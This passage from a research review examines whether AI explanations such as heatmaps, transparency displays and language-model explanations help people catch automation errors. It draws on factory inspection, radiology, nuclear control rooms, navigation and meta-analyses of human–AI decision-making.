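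Systematic errors are also much easier to find by looking at many cases together. A developer who compared the pneumonia heatmaps of 100 patients over 80 would see the same bones coloured in many of them, without having to diagnose any of the patients. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (2025) recommends this kind of review, comparing the inputs that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to wrong ones. It warns that the two sets may overlap. If they do, even a reviewer with every case could not identify the wrong predictions from their explanations, and a clinician with one patient has much less information.

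## Finding defects on a factory line

In a factory, heatmaps explaining an AI's predictions helped workers find small defects in circuit boards. The workers became better at rejecting the AI's wrong predictions as well as accepting its correct ones. Explanations have worked less well in medical diagnosis, where they have mostly made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

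### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Each of 48 workers judged photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, of which 172 were faultless and 28 had a missing, wrong or faulty component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. They could compare each photograph with a reference image of a faultless board, as they do in their normal work.

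An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could make mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 22 workers to see the score alone and 26 to see it with a heatmap, which coloured the places where the board differed most from defect-free boards.

The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

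Balanced accuracy gives defective and sound boards equal weight, however rare defects are. A worker who approved every board would judge 86% of these boards correctly but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%, the same as guessing.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Error-catching rate | 86.4% | 96.9% |
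| Needless override rate | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), and speed did not differ significantly. Both error rates fell. By the signal detection formulas, *d′* rose from about 2.6 to 4.1 while the criterion barely changed, so workers with heatmaps were much better at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to accept it.

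Most of the mistakes that the heatmaps prevented were needless overrides. These fell from about 13 per worker to 3, while missed AI errors fell from 0.7 to 0.2. A needless override can be dangerous, because a worker who overrules a correct warning approves a defective board. Workers who saw only the score approved about five of the 28 defective boards, and the AI had flagged at least three of those five. Workers with heatmaps approved about two.

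The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did worse than that, so they would have done better by following it every time. With heatmaps, 19 of the 26 workers did better than the AI.

The evidence on catching errors is weaker than these percentages suggest. According to the study's supplement, the AI made only five errors, flagging three faultless boards and passing two defective ones. Workers shown only the score missed 15 of 110 chances to correct these errors, and workers shown heatmaps missed 4 of 130. The difference was statistically significant, which suggests that other workers would also benefit from heatmaps, but the five errors may not be typical of the AI's errors on other boards. If the heatmaps were unusually clear for one or two of the five, the benefit on other boards could be much smaller.

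Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 288 people who were not factory workers. Heatmaps raised the rate at which they caught errors from 65.8% to 79.1% and lowered the rate at which they needlessly overrode the AI from 7.1% to 4.8%. This is good evidence that the benefit does not depend on experience, but the participants saw the same 200 boards as the factory workers, and therefore the same five AI errors.

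### Radiologists with a similar display

The same paper describes a 2024 experiment in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Again, everyone saw a score from 0 to 100, and 52 also saw a heatmap, this time made with Grad-CAM.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
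| Error-catching rate | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Needless override rate | 27.6% | 17.9% |

Balanced accuracy rose even though the radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions, because the AI was right about 45 X-rays and wrong about only five. On average, heatmaps reduced needless overrides from 12.4 to 8.1 per radiologist and increased missed AI errors from 2.1 to 2.5, so each radiologist made about four fewer mistakes in total.

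All of the gain came from X-rays without lesions. The share of these that radiologists correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%, while the share of lesions they found stayed the same. In a hospital, this would mean fewer unnecessary CT scans, but radiologists would not find more cancers.

Unlike the factory workers, the radiologists became only slightly better at telling good advice from bad (*d′* rose from about 0.8 to 0.9). They mainly became more willing to accept the AI's advice, as their criterion rose from 0.2 to 0.45. The fall in their error-catching rate could be due to chance, since even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 1. But the result doesn't support the idea that heatmaps help radiologists catch errors, so the paper's claim that heatmaps help experts overrule wrong predictions depends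 on the factory results.

### Why the factory task suits heatmaps

A circuit board holds many small components, and a worker with ten seconds to check it may not look closely at all of them. The heatmap shows where to look first. The worker can then compare that spot with the same spot on the reference image, and can usually see within seconds whether a component is missing or the heatmap has marked a speck of dust or a change in the light. Workers can therefore tell correct warnings from wrong ones by checking them, as the safety argument requires.

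The heatmap can also show defects that the score misses. The AI calculates the score from how similar the whole picture is to pictures of faultless boards, so a small defect may barely lower it. The heatmap shows the difference at each point, so the same defect could appear as a bright spot on a board that the AI has passed. The heatmap tells workers where the differences are, which the score alone does not, although Senoner and colleagues write that it adds no information "from an AI perspective".

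Senoner and colleagues point out that faultless boards of one type always look identical, while healthy chests vary from patient to patient. A radiologist therefore has no equivalent of the reference image and still has to decide whether a faint shadow in the coloured area is a lesion. The colour may make the shadow seem more suspicious, but as with the biased pneumonia model, the heatmap does not show what the network found there.

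Senoner and colleagues suggest another possible reason that heatmaps helped only a little in Jabbour's experiment: the biased models may have reduced clinicians' trust in the AI. That may be part of the reason, but the radiologists in Senoner's own experiment saw no deliberately biased model, and heatmaps did not help them catch errors either.

The factory result is unusual. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that many showed no benefit or even harm. When people had to judge the image itself, as inspectors and radiologists do, heatmaps usually helped only if the AI was right. Benefits when the AI was wrong were more common in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output. How the heatmap was made had surprisingly little effect, which suggests that the difference between boards and X-rays matters more than the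 difference between the two kinds of heatmap.

Defects were also more common in the experiments (14% of images) than in normal work. Senoner and colleagues argue that this probably had little effect on the comparison, since both groups saw the same images. But people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the experiments cannot show whether heatmaps would help more or less on a line where one board in a thousand is defective.

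### Missing and misplaced highlights

A heatmap that shows people where to look can also draw their attention away from a defect elsewhere. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this with two simulations of a chocolate factory. In each, 30 people from a university's participant pool looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty.

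Before each picture, participants saw the AI's verdict on the chocolate, "faulty" or "okay". In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The researchers invented the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand so they could control what went wrong. In 10% of trials, the AI correctly reported a fault but the box was around an intact bar.

The easier experiment used six types of fault, some of them obvious. The harder one used only fractures, which people had found the hardest to see. The table shows how often participants made the wrong decision, first without boxes and then with them.

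| AI verdict | Position of the box | Easier experiment | Harder experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly reports a fault | On the fault | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Correctly reports a fault | On an intact bar | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Misses a fault | No box | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Reports a fault that isn't there | On an intact bar | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
| Correctly reports no fault | No box | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |

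Only the changes in the top two rows were statistically significant. In the harder experiment, correct boxes nearly eliminated missed faults, but misplaced boxes led people to miss more than half of the faults. Correct boxes were much more common, so the overall error rate still fell from 24.3% to 12.5%. The average decision time fell from 3.4 seconds to 2.2.

Misplaced boxes led people to reject correct advice. Even with those included, boxes reduced the rate of needless overrides in the harder experiment from about 24% to 9%. The share of AI errors that people caught barely changed, at 74% without boxes and 71% with them. One reason may be that when the AI missed a fault, there was no box to help people find it. The Siemens workers, by contrast, saw a heatmap for every board, including those the AI had passed.

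### Where people looked

An eye tracker recorded where participants looked before deciding. In the harder experiment, they looked at the real fault in 74.9% of the relevant trials without boxes, but in only 53.6% when a box was in the wrong place. They also searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. Their total decision time hardly changed, because they spent some of it looking at the box. A manager monitoring only decision times would therefore have missed the reduced search.

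When a box was misplaced, people tended to check it, see an intact bar and conclude that the AI was wrong. These mistakes did not come from blind trust, since the chocolate was faulty and anyone who believed the AI's verdict would have been right every time. Checking the box worked well for false alarms, where it saved about a second without causing more errors.

Müller and colleagues suggest two reasons for it. Participants may not have known that an AI can reach the right verdict and still highlight the wrong place, in which case training might help. Or they may have known the fault could be elsewhere but decided searching 81 bars was too much work. In that case, the remedy would be a better display, or no highlight when its position is unreliable.

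Search times varied gradually from person to person, and only a few people barely searched. The averages therefore reflect a general tendency to search less, not a few careless participants.

Research on older detection aids found similar problems. Müller and colleagues cite a mammography study in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to judge patients cancer-free when there was cancer elsewhere in the image. In another study, complete circles around suspected tumours helped readers find tumours inside the circles more than broken circles did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside.

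With boxes available, people overlooked 54.1% of faults when the box was in the wrong place and 50.9% when the AI had missed the fault and shown no box, so misplaced boxes were not clearly worse than missing ones. Making boxes available increased overlooked faults more in the misplaced-box cases because, when boxes were not available, the AI's correct message that the chocolate was faulty had encouraged people to keep looking.

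Whether boxes help overall depends on how often they are misplaced. In the harder experiment, a correct box reduced missed faults by 30.8 percentage points, and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, boxes on correctly reported faults would prevent more missed faults than they caused as long as fewer than about 55% of them were misplaced. A factory could estimate how often its boxes are misplaced by checking them against known defects. The participants were mostly students and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, so experienced inspectors who rarely see a fault might search differently.

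### Judging quality without a right answer

Many inspectors have to decide whether a visible flaw is bad enough to matter. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll showed people pictures of faulty chocolate bars and asked whether to keep or discard each one. In half the trials, a heatmap marked the areas that had led an AI to judge the chocolate faulty.

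The heatmaps did not change how much chocolate people discarded overall. However, they led people to discard more when a fault was large but hard to notice, and less when it was small but conspicuous. This may be because a large patch of colour makes a faint flaw look serious, while a small patch makes a conspicuous one look minor.

The effect appeared only when people relied entirely on the heatmap without inspecting the original photograph. Showing the photograph first, or beside the heatmap, might therefore prevent it. The experiment had no correct answer, so it could not measure how often people caught errors. A factory could instead check whether inspectors apply the same standard to the same flaw with and without the heatmap.

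### Recent tools for inspectors

Heatmaps are now used in inspection tools outside the laboratory. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) describes the initial deployment of a system for inspecting manufactured parts, developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Inspectors used to view each photograph in a separate viewer and record their decisions in a spreadsheet. The new tool uses a heatmap to propose possible defects, and the inspector accepts, rejects or redraws the outline of each one. It also records these decisions so that trainees can compare their work with experts'.

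The parts are harder to inspect than circuit boards because they are made of reflective metal, and a scratch can blend into a bright reflection. Szklarzewski and colleagues tested 19 defect detectors on photographs of them and found that none was reliably best. On a measure that combines missed defects and false alarms, one detector scored 0.86 out of 1 on one set of photographs and 0.17 on another with different colouring. The benchmark scored whole photographs, so it did not measure how often a heatmap marked the wrong part of a defective piece. The chocolate experiments suggest that developers should measure this before inspectors rely on the heatmaps.

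Other researchers are adding written explanations to heatmaps. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) uses a language model to explain displays such as a circuit-board heatmap with a quality score and a cutoff of 90, much like the one at Siemens. According to the text it produces, the colours show where the model found an anomaly, but not the type of defect or its cause. This could prevent some misunderstandings, but the study measures how well people feel they understand the display and how much they trust it, not whether they catch more errors.

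Inspectors' decisions can also change the AI. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a method that lets quality engineers correct a detector's mistakes by editing its stored examples of normal parts, without retraining it. An engineer could immediately stop the detector from repeatedly flagging a harmless reflection. But if the engineer mistook a real defect for a reflection, the correction could make the detector overlook similar defects on later parts, and a heatmap based on the same examples might no longer highlight them.

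## Operators in industrial control rooms

The operator of a power station, refinery or chemical plant has to judge a process while its temperatures, pressures and flows keep changing. An inspector judging a circuit board, by contrast, can compare it with a picture of a faultless one, and the board does not change while they look. One fault in a plant can set off alarms in several parts of it, and may get worse while the operator checks a recommendation.

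Automation does much of the routine work in control rooms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, note that operators may monitor a plant for long periods and then have to act suddenly when an automated system fails. Some systems recommend a response and others carry it out. One support system, developed by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, diagnoses faults and recommends actions but does not perform them. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, say that a key question for such systems is how much of their logic operators need to understand.

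Approving each step takes attention. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* compared management by consent, which requires this approval, with management by exception, which does not, during a simulated emergency. People responded faster to a second task under management by exception, which suggests a lower workload, although the effect varied between measures. Requiring operators to read an explanation before they approve a step adds to the work of management by consent.

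### Three levels of transparency

Automation transparency means showing what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. The best-known model of it, Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency (SAT), comes from US military research. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably follow. *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, by Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen, similarly divides an operator's awareness of automation into its current status, the meaning of that status and its future states.

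In an invented example, a methanol tank needs a steady inflow of nitrogen to keep up its pressure while a pump draws methanol out. A support system concludes that the main nitrogen supply has failed.

| SAT level | Information | Message to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal and proposed action | "To protect tank pressure, switch to backup nitrogen and cut pump power to 60%." |
| 2 | Reasoning | "The main nitrogen flow meter reads zero while the pump is running." |
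| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Pressure should fall for two minutes and recover within six. Confidence: 85%." |

Designers usually add the levels cumulatively, so an operator with level 3 sees all three messages.

If the flow meter has broken and the nitrogen supply is fine, the level 1 message still looks sensible. With level 2, the operator knows that the diagnosis rests on one meter and can compare it with the pressure gauge. If the pressure is steady, the meter is probably wrong. Level 3 adds a forecast that the operator can check against the plant over the next few minutes, a second check that a pharmacist approving a vial doesn't get. The forecast check helps only if the operator can still reverse the action when the forecast fails.

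The SAT model is influential but has limited support. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found that eight of its studies (47%) had used SAT to design their displays. In one, a robotic member of a military squad showed its current resources at level 1, its priorities at level 2 and the effect on its future resources at level 3. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the attempts to validate the model and concluded that it was too early to accept it. Different designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, so a result for level 2 in one experiment may be a poor guide to level 2 on another screen. Performance and trust sometimes improved as the levels increased, but the effects on workload and situation awareness were mostly weak or absent.

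### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The most realistic tests of transparency took place in a laboratory at Halden, Norway. The laboratory has two full-scope simulators of nuclear power plants, which professional crews operate from a control room while researchers control the scenarios from a gallery, according to the institute that runs it (IFE, 2021).

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments there with licensed crews. In Experiments 1 and 2, the displays made visible the automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, define the five types:

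- Interlocks prevent people from carrying out certain actions in safety-critical situations.
- Controllers regulate components, for example to hold a temperature or pressure.
- Limitations keep values within their normal operating range.
- Protections keep values within safety limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Both experiments appeared to confirm that crews perform better when they can see this automation at work. This is plausible, since an operator who can see that an interlock is blocking an unresponsive valve does not waste time looking for a mechanical fault.

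Experiment 3, from 2009, tested transparency for an agent that ran whole procedures. The agent brought the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power while doing basic monitoring. Slides by Jamieson in a collection edited by Johnsen (2011), *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, show the agent's displays. A ring of circles showed the status of current and planned activities, and a panel listed the steps of the current activity with any alarms. When the agent encountered a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state. The operator then had to solve the problem and press "Continue".

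This time, transparency did not produce the benefits that Skraaning and Jamieson had found for individual components. The slides also report that overall task performance was no different between crews with and without the agent, but crews with the agent were worse at detection. The displays increased trust in the automation. Operators said the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, but that it was unclear what to do when the agent paused. They also wanted more control over the agent.

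More trust alongside worse detection is worrying, but the two results come from different comparisons. Detection was worse when crews had the agent, which does not show that the displays made them less observant. There are no reported figures from any of the three experiments for how often crews accepted or rejected wrong recommendations, so their error-catching rates are unknown.

### Why the agent displays may have failed

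Skraaning and colleagues attribute the 2009 result to overload and distraction. Operators running a plant must divide their attention between the display about the automation and the displays about the plant. The researchers expect that showing everything about advanced automation would "almost certainly" give operators too much information.

The explanation is plausible, but other features of the experiment could have produced the same result. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the researchers also varied the staffing of multiple reactor units, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. They might have used the displays better after months of practice, or if the agent had given them instructions when it paused. There is less support for the idea that crews lost track of the plant because the agent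 was doing the work. Process experts reviewed 17 probable cases of this, and the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

The layout of the information may matter as much as the amount. With an interlock display, operators find the explanation of one event in one place, whereas the agent had its own screens, which they had to relate to the rest of the plant. Hall et al. (2023) tested computer-based procedures and found some performance benefits when the procedure showed plant indicators but did not include the controls. Showing the relevant readings beside each proposed step could save operators from searching for them, and keeping the controls separate from the procedure would give them a moment to reconsider. Nobody at Halden compared this layout with the agent's screens, so it is a suggestion for testing.

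Hiding the automation can be much worse. Skraaning and colleagues point to the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 passenger jet, in which a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed the system would work reliably in the background. The pilots' operations manual did not mention it, and the pilots fought automation they could not identify. But hidden automation can also save lives. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently, and a driver would gain little from an explanation during a skid. Neither system needed approval before acting, so these cases help show whether people should know that automation is acting, but tell us much less about whether reasons help them judge a proposal.

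### Accepting and rejecting an aid's advice

The best evidence on acceptance and rejection comes from a laboratory task with unmanned vehicles. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024), 131 students each did 200 missions. For each mission, they had to choose the better of two vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use, the risk of discovery and obstacles such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

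In half of the missions, the aid showed only how important it judged each factor to be. In the other half, it also showed how it made its calculations, which conditions it considered and how they would affect both options. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. Showing more of the aid's reasoning therefore does not always overload people, at least when they have one decision to make and up to 25 seconds to make it.

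Earlier experiments with similar tasks measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. In two of them, by Monica Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency helped people tell good advice from bad but also made them more willing to agree. Most of the benefit came from accepting more correct recommendations rather than rejecting more wrong ones. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people shown more information rejected fewer wrong recommendations and became worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones. If an aid is right 75% of the time, overall accuracy can rise even though people catch fewer of its errors.

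How closely people check advice also depends on how reliable they expect it to be. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. When reliability was low, transparency helped them reject wrong advice. When it was high, transparency did not reduce their acceptance of wrong advice, perhaps because they no longer read the information closely. Plant automation is normally very reliable, so the high-reliability result probably applies better to control rooms.

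*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) measured how often participants verified an aid's advice with a calculator, which they could use at a financial cost. Transparency made them verify less, but their decisions were no more accurate. The paper treats the reduction in checking as a benefit because it saved time. That is fair for low-risk missions, but an operator who relies on an explanation instead of an independent check loses a way to catch errors the explanation does not reveal. When more money was at stake, participants verified more and rejected more of the wrong advice.

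Telling people how confident the aid was changed their behaviour without improving it. Some students in the 2024 experiment saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and the display had no overall effect. Similarly, in an older experiment on icing, pilots who saw an updated confidence level were less prone to automation bias, but many made it a rule to disagree whenever confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes right.

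*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that greater transparency helped people use advice more accurately, but that letting them choose the level of transparency brought no further benefit. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis in which transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also significantly increased people's dependence on automation.

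Rejecting wrong advice was easier in these experiments than it is in a control room. The students had only two options, so rejecting the wrong one gave them the right answer. An operator who rejects a proposed valve setting still has to find a better one while the pressure is falling, which makes rejection less attractive. The students also saw wrong advice in a quarter of cases and had no other process to watch.

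Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that simplified models and tasks predict what happens in complex workplaces. They reviewed Halden's data and found that a standard prediction did not hold in two experiments with automated procedures: that more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. In a related debate, they argued for building knowledge through prototypes and realistic simulations rather than mainly through models "of questionable predictive value". The Halden agent is a reason to take this argument seriously, but full-scope experiments are expensive and vary many things at once. Laboratory tasks are still the easiest place to give people enough wrong advice to measure how they respond.

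### Navigators and collision avoidance

Ships' officers face a problem more like the plant operator's, since other vessels keep moving while the officers read explanations. In a 2024 experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*).

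Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, but they took longer to understand the display. The delay matters little in open water, but in a crowded strait a navigator might understand the plan and approve it too late. The task measured how well the navigators understood the system. They need that understanding to catch its errors, but they could understand a wrong plan and still approve it.

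### AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu and colleagues tested support for operators in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and divided them into four groups of 23. The analysis covered 87 of them.

Group 1 had an ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. Group 2 also had alarm rationalisation, which filters out less important alarms. Group 3 had this filtering and on-screen procedures, and Group 4 had both, plus AI decision support. The AI detected faults early, described their possible consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps for the current situation. In SAT terms, it supplied a proposed action and a projected outcome.

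Each participant managed three faults. The table compares Group 4 with Group 3, so it shows what the AI added.

| Fault | Difficulty | Significant differences with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Low | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better overall performance |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Medium | Same benefits, with more accurate settings and less serious consequences |
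| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | High | More alarms acknowledged |

The gains with the two easier faults were large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. With the hardest fault, the two groups differed significantly only in how many alarms people acknowledged. The researchers made 34 comparisons between these groups, and one or two would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

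The AI did not significantly change error rates for any of the three faults. It mainly helped people deal sooner with faults they could usually handle anyway. In the alarm flood, where participants most needed help, the simpler measure of filtering alarms worked better, and participants who had it made significantly fewer errors than those with the ordinary system. This fits Skraaning and colleagues' concern about overload, since filtering removes information from the screen while an explanation adds to it. However, each group had only 21 to 23 people, and the AI may have had a benefit too small for the experiment to detect.

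The experiment did not test wrong advice. Early detection, the list of consequences and the shortened steps were also presented together, so it is unclear which of them helped. If the system had misdiagnosed the nitrogen fault, the shortened steps might have led participants to the wrong valve more quickly, because those with AI support opened fewer of the full procedures during the easiest fault, and those procedures were one place where they could have noticed a mismatch.

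### Language models and dashboards

Language models also let operators and managers get plant data by asking for it. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a conversational assistant based on a language model with an ordinary dashboard. They assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to one or the other for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity.

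The assistant reduced mental workload overall and helped people finish the less demanding tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface consistently led to greater accuracy, and participants did not prefer the assistant as the sole basis for later decisions. People who rated themselves as good with data did not reliably respond differently from the rest.

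The study measured how willing people were to rely on each system afterwards. It did not measure how often they accepted a wrong answer, and the data did not change while they worked. Its findings therefore apply more directly to a manager planning production than to an operator in an alarm flood.

A dashboard can show readings that a written answer leaves out, which could matter a lot at the approval step. In the methanol tank example, a written answer might explain clearly that nitrogen flow has stopped without mentioning that the pressure is steady. A dashboard would keep the pressure gauge in view whether or not the operator thought to ask about it. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with a graphical overview and evidence that users can verify. To help operators catch errors, the overview should include readings that the assistant did not use, since one of them may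 contradict its answer.

### Conventional automation and machine learning

In these experiments, only the conversational assistant clearly used machine learning. The interlocks and procedures at Halden followed logic that engineers had written. In the vehicle experiments, the researchers set how often the aid would be right. Amazu and colleagues call their support system AI, a term that can cover both learned models and models that engineers build from their knowledge of a plant.

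Conventional automation can be hard to follow. A 2002 paper by Stephanie Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, reprinted in Johnsen's collection, examines predictive controllers, which use a model of the process to adjust large sections of a refinery. The existing displays spread tables of numbers over several pages and did not help operators monitor the controllers or diagnose problems effectively. The researchers designed a graphical display that brought the information together. They could show what the controller was doing because its model and limits were already explicit.

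The reasoning level of transparency is the hardest to transfer to machine learning, because a display can state exactly which condition triggered an interlock, but an explanation of a neural network is usually an approximation. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that operators of such systems may have to settle for "attainable comprehension", a simplified rationale that lets them justify the system's decisions and build trust in them. This is the wrong goal for an approval step, because a rationale designed to build trust could do so equally well when the decision is wrong.

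Goals and projected outcomes should transfer better, because an operator can compare them with the plant however the system computed them. A forecast that pressure will recover in six minutes is just as easy to check if it comes from a neural network. The older findings about people probably carry over too, since operators are likely to have as little spare attention in an alarm flood, and to check a reliable system as rarely, whether its logic is written or learned. *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)*, a 2026 framework for nuclear plants, classifies AI systems by function, type of algorithm and degree of autonomy. The Halden results suggest that autonomy deserves particular attention, since the benefits of transparency disappeared when one agent took over the whole procedure.

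Some failures would not show up at any of the three levels of transparency. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists cases in which automation gives misleading support, works outside its limits or hides a plant fault by compensating for it. Researchers at Halden now study such failures with individual operators in a simulator of a small reactor. A controller might, for example, hide a slow leak by adding water. Its goal and reasoning would be sound, and its forecast of a steady water level would be correct until the supply ran out. An operator could find the leak sooner from a display of how much water the controller was adding than from an explanation of why.

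## When to show the advice and how to make checking easier

In a few seconds, an operator can check a display of how much water a controller is adding against the rest of the plant. Many explanations are much harder to check, and pooled experiments suggest that on average they improve decisions very little. Some researchers have therefore tried to make checking easier, and others have changed when the advice appears.

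### What pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Two have compared people who saw AI advice with an explanation to people who saw the advice alone, and to people who worked without AI. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine suitable articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 27. Both express the effect as a standardised mean difference (SMD):

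SMD = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

| Meta-analysis | Explained advice compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Advice alone | 999 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | Advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | No AI | 5,083 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
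| Haag | No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |

Most of the benefit comes from the advice itself rather than the explanations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a person with explanations has about a 53% chance of outscoring a person with advice alone (SMD 0.09) and a 64% chance of outscoring a person without AI (SMD 0.52).

Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag found an SMD of 0.05, which was not significant, in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled SMD fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The effect also did not differ significantly between feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals.

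The average effect is near zero, but effects in individual experiments can be large in either direction. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The largest gain in their sample came from van der Waa's insulin experiment, which found no significant improvement in correct decisions.

Both meta-analyses pooled accuracy, so they do not show whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones and did not meaningfully improve average accuracy.

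Studies of specialists have found that explanations bring either no clear benefit or a modest one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps added, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations significantly raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse with explanations than with predictions alone.

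*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses a higher standard, comparing people who worked with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse than the better of the two (−0.23 on a scale like the SMD), and explanations made no significant difference.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). For example, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, an AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

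### Feedback on past decisions

In most of these experiments, participants had little opportunity to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). Only ten included conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case.

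When people had explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the estimate was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between them could account for the result.

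A hospital could show endoscopists the laboratory result for each polyp alongside the AI's label and their own diagnosis. A factory could do the same for parts that inspectors later examine more closely. But an intensive care doctor never learns what a different dose would have done, so they could easily draw the wrong lesson from feedback on the patient's outcome.

### The cost of checking

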